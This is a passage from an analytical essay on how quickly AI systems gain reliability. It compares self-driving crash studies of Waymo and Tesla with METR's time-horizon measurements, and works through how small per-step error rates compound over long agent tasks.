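Google's test fleet, the best known, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot schemes, along with regulations that officials could revise as evidence came in.

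At the same speed and hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in only five months. But a company would normally put that many cars on the road only after deciding that they were safe enough to carry the public, so the best evidence about deaths comes from crash records after the launch.

Aerospace engineers knew similar calculations long before. At the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, 3/*e* is three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Nobody can run that test, so designers have to argue that the aircraft is safe based on how they built it.

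The safety researcher Phil Koopman considers the RAND calculation dated. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists several reasons why a favourable result might not show that the cars are acceptably safe. Human crash rates vary a lot with the conditions, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. A good average can also hide negligent driving, or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. Every software update may also invalidate earlier experience, which is the reason most relevant to AI. In the same thread, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND paper ignores two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

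### Updates that reach every customer at once

The usual objection to comparing AI agents with cars is that software is easier to improve and distribute. A company can send a fix to all its customers overnight and learn from mistakes that any of them report. In the 1/*i*² example, reaching 99.99% means finding a failure that occurs once in 10 million attempts. An office that handles 10,000 invoices a month would see that failure once every 83 years on average, while a supplier serving 1,000 such offices would see it about once a month.

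Patel argued that serving another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy mostly conceded the point, agreeing that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

Koopman's remark about updates is a partial reply. If an update invalidates the earlier evidence, the number of attempts between updates limits how low an error rate anyone can prove. The supplier with 1,000 offices and weekly updates would process about 2.3 million invoices between updates. If none went wrong, that would show an error rate below 1 in 770,000, far better than the office needs. For a fleet of cars that drives 5 million miles a week and is also updated weekly, a week without a death would show only that the death rate is below 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate in the RAND report.

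Frequent updates therefore make it much harder to prove reliability only where failures must be very rare. Most updates don't change everything, so engineers can reuse some earlier evidence if they can show which behaviour stayed the same. This is harder to show for a retrained neural network than for a program with one altered line. Fast distribution also carries a risk, because a bad update reaches everyone at once. A cautious supplier would try each update on a few customers first and accept having fewer attempts to learn from.

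### Several nines at once?

Patel also suggested that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing. A car has to respond correctly to a person waving it down the road, even if that gesture never appeared in its training data. Today's general models already have much of this ability, so deploying them in a new field might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which would still be hard but wouldn't take ten years.

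Karpathy agreed that general models have broader abilities than a system made for one task, but said they were still "pretty fallible", with many gaps to fill. He also thought software engineering was harder than driving in some ways, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, while programming is much broader. At the time, he expected it would take about a decade to produce agents that someone could employ like an intern.

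Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents were writing 80% of it by December. In February 2026 he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That month he described asking an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard, which it finished in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he would have expected the job to take a weekend three months earlier.

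The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) that Karpathy had almost stopped writing code himself by March, and that in May he joined the team at Anthropic that does the first stage of training its models. At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in April, he said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent and that he "just trusted the system more and more", as quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

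This is good evidence that Karpathy's October forecast was too slow, at least for coding. It also supports the idea that a better general model can remove many kinds of failure at once, which would have to happen for each nine to take no more work than the last. It is weaker evidence about how many nines the agents gained, because Karpathy was describing how much he used them. As in Huang and colleagues' model, a small gain in accuracy can change usage abruptly.

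Not remembering a correction is also hard to interpret. If he had carefully reviewed 300 changes in a row and found nothing to fix, he could be fairly sure that fewer than 1% contained a fault he could spot. That figure excludes security holes he would have missed, and people probably review a system less as they come to trust it.

He also kept the distinction between casual and serious code. According to The Decoder, he still advised people in early 2026 to watch the agents "like a hawk" wherever the code mattered, because their mistakes had shifted from simple syntax errors to subtle conceptual ones, such as making a wrong assumption and building on it without checking. Such errors take longer to find, so each one can do more damage even as errors become less frequent. At the Sequoia event he contrasted vibe coding with "agentic engineering", in which professionals use agents but keep their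 previous quality standards. Dubach quotes him as saying, "You're still responsible for your software just as before".

### Products that need only one or two nines

Many products never need the later nines, and even the office's payments can do without them if a clerk checks each one cheaply and well. Karpathy applies his argument only where failure does great harm, so his conclusion covers fewer products than it first appears to. A product that works without supervision takes a long time to build, but a supervised version may be worth selling soon after the demonstration. The supervised version also helps shorten the wait, because the people who correct its mistakes find the failures that engineers need to fix.

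A product can also need more nines as people use it more. Patel told Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. Karpathy replied that it would be very easy to break some important system once in seven years. They agreed that an agent constantly producing code would do seven years of work in much less calendar time. If a company's agents did the work of 100 programmers and caused one disaster for every seven years of a programmer's work, the company would have a disaster about every 26 days.

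The break-even success rate for a single task is the same at any volume. But a company that can survive only one disaster in ten years needs two more nines of reliability when its agents do 100 times as much work, because each task must be 100 times less likely to cause a disaster. Each step of a long task needs still more nines, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

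## Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

Driving is the best-documented case of machines adding nines to their reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%. Companies have worked on it for decades, American regulators collect their crash reports, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. If error costs alone kept driverless cars off the road, the cars should have driven about as well as people long before anyone let them carry passengers. If they lacked skill, they should have failed more often than people during that period.

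### How long each stage took

Most of the Waymo dates below come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

| Date | Stage | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | A Carnegie Mellon truck drives itself on roads | – |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo | 23 years |
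| About 2014 | Karpathy gets a faultless ride around Palo Alto | 5 years |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | 6 years |
| 2022 | San Francisco follows | 2 years |
| 2023 | Los Angeles follows | 1 year |
| September 2026 | Waymo serves 14 cities | 3 years |

Google's project took 11 years to reach its first city but reached later ones much faster. On 8 July 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, the company was opening rides to the public in three of the four, according to Compton. Those eight weeks cover only the last stage of a launch. Before launching in Germany, for example, Waymo plans to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel (*US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to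 launch in Germany*, Digital Journal, 2026). Still, this record fits Patel's suggestion that moving a working system to a new place is much quicker than building the first one.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind the institute's announcement, that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. A company with a small driverless fleet can therefore lose its whole business to one bad error.

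### Two studies of Waymo's crashes

The two main sources on Waymo's safety are the company's own data page and the IIHS study. They count different crashes and compare them with different human benchmarks.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| What counts | Any crash with a reported injury | Any crash a reasonable person would report to the police |
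| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Both start from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, while people often don't report quite serious crashes. A raw comparison would therefore make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

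Waymo deals with this by counting only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It builds its human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

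Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They began with 1,692 records, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and discarded those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. Of the 736 that remained, they judged 159 at least possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. Waymo's rate was between 25% and 40% of the human rate (95% confidence interval).

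Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective, though they counted doubtful cases against the cars. The study is also only partly independent, because its mileage figures come from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage data for the same calculation.

In Austin the study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo (3.60 per million miles) than for human drivers (3.48). But the Waymo figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million there, compared with a benchmark of 3.25. Injury crashes are a different measure, but this result makes it unlikely that Austin is an exception.

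Waymo's safety advantage is harder to measure precisely in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of this fivefold gap. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the denser parts of the city, where people crash more. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark and 76% fewer than the IIHS's, so the evidence that it crashes less than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence for how much less.

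Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating the benchmarks is enough to reduce crashes if the cars replace typical driving, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive driver.

### How many nines is that?

The IIHS rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles can be written as almost any number of nines of reliability, depending on the unit of measurement. The table below assumes five-mile trips and a car that averages 20 miles per hour and makes one decision per second, or 180 decisions per mile.

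| Unit | Waymo: one crash in | Nines | Human drivers: one crash in | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 141 million | 8.1 | 44 million | 7.6 |
| Mile | 781,000 | 5.9 | 246,000 | 5.4 |
| Five-mile trip | 156,000 | 5.2 | 49,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000-mile year | 79 | 1.9 | 25 | 1.4 |

A car that made ten decisions a second would gain another nine in the first row without driving any better. The per-decision figure also doesn't measure how often the car chooses correctly, since most poor choices on the road don't end in a crash. Only the gap between the cars and human drivers is the same in every unit, at about half a nine, because Waymo's crash rate is always about a third of the human rate.

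The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents of any severity in the IIHS sample, which gives 5.1 nines per mile. A Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to ten crashes, and counting only those raises the figure to 6.7. Crashes that caused serious injury or death occurred about 0.01 times per million miles in Waymo's data, which gives about eight nines.

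So it means little to say that cars have six nines of reliability and a coding agent has three. The payments office needs 99.9% reliability per invoice, but a car that completed 99.9% of its trips without crashing would crash about 50 times as often as a human driver.

### What the crash counts leave out

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer of these crashes than its benchmark, which implies about three. Even if all three were fatal, the difference could be chance, since human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo considers the distance too short to report deaths separately, which is consistent with the RAND calculation.

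In 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes the car was empty, which makes the injury figures look better because there was nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. That is a good answer about injuries, but empty driving also means fewer useful miles per crash. If the cars were empty for 48% of their miles, the IIHS rate would be about 2.5 crashes per million miles with a passenger. That would be 39% below the human rate of 4.06, instead of 68% below.

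Empty cars also add traffic. Whether Waymo's service causes more crashes overall depends on how many human-driven miles it replaces, not, as Waymo argues, on whether total driving rises by more than 80%. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced without adding injury crashes. If all its passengers would otherwise have taken trains or stayed at home, any amount of driving would add crashes.

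Crash counts also miss failures that don't cause a collision, such as when a car stops in the road and holds up an ambulance. Waymo correctly points out that its data include collisions with its stopped cars, but the data don't measure the delays. Both studies also exclude freeways, and Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

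Critics also question how far the cars drive themselves. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can ask a person at a remote centre for information. Karpathy told Patel that companies hadn't really removed the driver but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. Waymo says that its staff only give advice while the car remains in control, and that an outside audit found its practice in line with industry standards. Either way, the crash rates reflect the cars and their remote helpers together, so they are a fair guide to the safety of the service but may overstate what the software could do alone.

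In the same October 2025 interview, Karpathy said he thought Waymo ran so few cars because they were uneconomical. The service has grown a great deal since then, but growth doesn't prove that it makes a profit. Even a car that never crashed would be a poor replacement for a taxi driver if it cost more to run than it earned in fares.

### Tesla's later start

Tesla relies on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. It began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total reached one million in early September, by the company's count (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces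 Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and nearly two million by the end of that month.

The word "notable" matters, because the federal data that Motorhead compiled contain three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. That makes 24, or about 12 per million miles. The newsletter's title overstates what these numbers show, because the human rate of 4.06 covers crashes that people would report to the police, whereas many of Tesla's were trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one in which the company's new two-seat Cybercab collided with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, but also a Cybercab crash at 5 miles per hour that sent someone to hospital.

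Waymo's 372 incidents of any severity, about 7.4 per million miles, are a closer comparison. Tesla's rate is higher, but the reporting rules changed between the two periods, and IIHS had already removed incidents such as scrapes in car parks. Tesla may also be improving. If its mileage figures are right, it had about 18 crashes per million miles through August and about six in September. With counts this small, the fall could easily be partly luck.

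The companies differ most clearly in how they use people. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, in four cases after the car had stopped or couldn't continue. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox describes a person driving remotely at the time of a crash. Human help can therefore introduce new errors.

Tesla's service is still much smaller than Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla nationally.

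### Slow progress by AI standards

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared driving with other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* For driving, it used reports from owners of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), about how far the car went before the driver took over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and treated an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task.

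On this measure, the length of drive that Tesla's system could manage doubled about every 20 months. In software, mathematics and science questions, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every two to six months. If the chance of failure per mile is constant, each doubling halves the error rate. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting errors tenfold, or about 3.3 halvings, which would take Tesla about five and a half years. This is much longer than the 20 to 30 months implied by Karpathy's recollection.

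The two estimates measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove Karpathy wrong. A driver takes over when a situation feels dangerous, often before the car has made a mistake, and owners may use the system only where they trust it. METR also warns that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data needed to include it, so the estimate describes only Tesla's consumer product.

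Even so, it counts against the idea that error costs were the whole explanation. High error costs can keep a system out of use, but they don't directly make its failure rate fall more slowly. They might do so indirectly, because engineers can let a coding model fail as many tests as they like but can't let a car crash thousands of times to learn from it.

### A high bar or a missing skill?

Suppose, using an invented number, that the car Karpathy rode in around 2014 would have crashed once every 2,500 miles without supervision. It would then have completed 99.8% of five-mile trips without crashing. A system that drafted letters that reliably would have been widely adopted in offices by the end of the year. But the car would have crashed about 100 times as often as a human driver, so it could have given a perfect demonstration and still been unusable as a product.

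The high reliability threshold explains why 99.8% wasn't good enough, but not why the car fell short, since millions of ordinary people meet the same threshold every day. The car was less skilled than they are, mostly in situations too rare to come up on a short ride. Crashes are no less harmful now, so the later success of driverless taxis must come from better driving or an easier task.

Driving therefore contradicts the strong version of the error-cost claim but fits the weak one. There was a large gap in skill, and because crashes are harmful, even a shortfall that few passengers would ever have noticed was a reason to keep the cars in trials.

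Tesla's consumer product isolates the effect of error costs more cleanly. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that customers have used FSD for years with a person ready to take over, while the company still only promises to let it drive their cars unsupervised next year. The system is already useful when a person checks it, but is unacceptable without that check. Human supervision is far from perfect. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. These counts can't show whether supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving without the mileage, but IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous and that many people trust such systems too much.

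A self-driving car company needs permission to operate as well as a capable car. In August 2026, Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to widen its service there and add Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Some of the delay between building a capable car and carrying paying passengers is the time it takes to convince officials, who are blamed for crashes but gain little from a quick launch.

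### A smaller map

Waymo started before its cars could drive everywhere. It made the job easier by limiting them to mapped streets in a few cities, without freeways or much snow.

The first is that fewer kinds of situation can arise, so the same software makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that 90% of a car's errors happen on the hardest 20% of its miles. If the company avoids those miles, the remaining 80% contain a tenth of the errors, so the error rate per mile falls to an eighth of what it was, a gain of 0.9 of a nine.

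Errors also do less harm on slower streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Across all the companies studied, Teoh and colleagues judged 14% of incidents worth reporting to the police when the driverless car was stationary, about 25% when it was moving at up to 10 miles per hour, and 43% when it was moving at 11 to 44. If the easier streets halved the average harm from a crash, the car could have twice as many crashes for the same total harm, which is equivalent to another 0.3 of a nine. Together the two effects come to 1.2 nines, or more than six years of progress at the pace METR estimated for Tesla.

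Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from their human figures too, but they couldn't match the streets exactly or separate the mileage by speed limit. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from easier driving. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood partly addresses this, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

A restricted service shows little about what a car could do outside its limits. Better evidence of growing skill is that Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has stayed roughly level while its service has spread to many more streets and cities. Earlier studies cited by Teoh and colleagues found crash rates 64% below the human rate for Google's cars in 2017 and 55% below for Waymo in 2024, compared with 68% in their own study. The methods differ, and the 2017 study came before the public service, so the small differences between these figures mean little. In October 2026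 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Much of its progress has been in driving in more places at about the same level of safety, which a count of nines per mile doesn't capture.

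## How small error rates grow over long tasks

A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. If every step has to be right, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
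| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A task ten times as long needs about one more nine of reliability at each step to keep the same overall success rate. Paying an invoice might take the office's system ten steps, such as finding the purchase order, comparing the amounts and entering the account number. If the system pays 97% of invoices correctly, it gets each step right about 99.7% of the time, so someone watching a single step would see a mistake about once in 330 attempts. To pay 99.9% of invoices correctly, which the office needs if nobody checks them, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time.

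### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps fail independently, and that the system never repairs a mistake.

Suppose a system makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were spread evenly across all tasks. The formula also underestimates completion rates when a system can correct its mistakes. For example, a coding agent can run its program, see an error message and fix the fault, and still complete the task.

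The formula overestimates success if the same steps are harder in a longer task. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 24-step chains eight times each, and also attempted versions extended to 48 steps eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 (72%) when another 24 followed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

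In a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and very little from the request for more answers. The models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to leading agents. But the drop is a reason not to estimate success on long tasks just by compounding the success rate measured on short ones.

### METR's time horizon

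Real tasks rarely consist of equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. It times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite METR used in the first half of 2026. For 29% of these tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied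 on an expert's estimate.

METR then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

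METR also requires the parts of each task to depend on each other. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows about the earlier ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. Citing The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6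 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still do worse than people at tasks that call for judgement. The length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success. If this one does too, a person who delegates a week-long task of this kind has about an even chance of getting it back done correctly.

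The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those, the time a human would need was itself an estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method.

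The human timings are another source of doubt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

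### A constant chance of failure, or a falling one?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with task length. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that each AI has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, if it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. An AI's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

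*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If the multiplication formula applies to minutes as it does to steps, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An AI with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. This would hold if a long task consisted of many small ones, if failing any of them could ruin the whole task, and if agents seldom recovered from their mistakes. Ord found that this formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

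A constant hazard fit people's results less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tried a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

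The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1. It rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, so an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a much larger λ but showed no clear trend in *k*.

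Ord changed position within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. Ord was convinced because that parameter, *k*, was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6.

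Hamilton takes the lower human value as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the overall failure rate across a mixture of easy and hard tasks can fall over time even if the rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of an AI's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The AI gets through the first hour on 50% of its tasks. Nine in ten of those are easy, so it gets through the second hour on 82% of them. The overall failure rate falls from 50% to 18%, although the hourly chance of failure on each task stays the same. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 and pointed out that mixing people of different abilities has the same effect on the human curve.

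Zhao uses this point to build a simple test for METR's curves. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the whole curve could have come from hazards that are constant within each task but differ between tasks, or from rising hazards. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which is 18% of its 50% horizon, so we can't tell from GPT-5's curve whether its hazard rises or falls within a task.

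Watching an agent partway through a task gives better evidence. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if the second half had been no riskier than the first. Its hazard rose sharply, at least in this kind of work. A manager can still use Hamilton's curve to predict success on a new batch of similar tasks, whatever produced it. But the curve doesn't show that an agent becomes more careful as it works and needs less supervision later.

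### GPT-5 and the missing 99% figure

The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal for work that needs 99%. Solving the Weibull formula for the horizon at success rate *q* gives

*T*(*q*) = *T*(50%) × (ln *q* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*)

For GPT-5, the 50% horizon, *T*(50%), is 137 minutes. With a constant hazard, *k* is 1, so the 80% horizon is 137 × 0.322, or 44 minutes. With *k* = 0.6, it is 21 minutes. The two horizons METR reports fix β at about 0.81, so its logistic curve can also be extended to 99%.

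| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes (reported) | about 30 seconds |

The reported 25 minutes is much closer to the *k* = 0.6 prediction than to the constant-hazard one. But this comparison is a weak test, because METR takes the 80% figure from its fitted curve rather than directly from the tasks that GPT-5 solved four times in five.

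Nguyen and Fithian give another reason for caution about that figure. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that it mostly does, but that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon falls within the flat range, where a small error in the estimated success rate changes the horizon a lot. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but warn that difficulty could also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks.

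At 99% reliability, the three curves give horizons from 7 seconds to 2 minutes, and small changes in *k* widen the range further. At *k* = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 74 seconds, while at 0.5 it would be less than 2 seconds. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is nonetheless only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible, but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

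Better models have not removed this uncertainty. If an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same formulas put its 99% horizon at 35 minutes with a constant hazard and at 2 minutes with *k* = 0.6. Someone deciding whether to leave the AI alone with a ten-minute job that has to be right would reach opposite conclusions from these two estimates.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that it would need many more tasks, that these would have to be very short and so harder to design and time, and that faulty tasks would affect the results much more. If 1% of tasks had a broken scoring program, even a perfect AI would score only 99%. By the same calculation as for the office's payments, confirming a 99% success rate at a single task length would require an AI to complete 299 tasks of that length without error, more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. Hamilton estimates that telling the two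 curves apart at the extremes, where failure rates are around 0.01%, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. Researchers could then estimate how fast reliability improves on a task of fixed length, even without knowing how reliable models are now. With a constant hazard, cutting the error rate tenfold, which adds a nine to reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), requires a tenfold longer horizon, or 3.3 doublings. Ord estimated two years per nine in 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling, each nine takes one year. With *k* = 0.6, each nine requires a 46-fold longer horizon, which takes about 20 months at the same pace. Either way, the time per nine stays constant as long as the doubling time does, as Karpathy supposed. These figures,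 however, extend the curves well beyond the range in which anyone has tested them.

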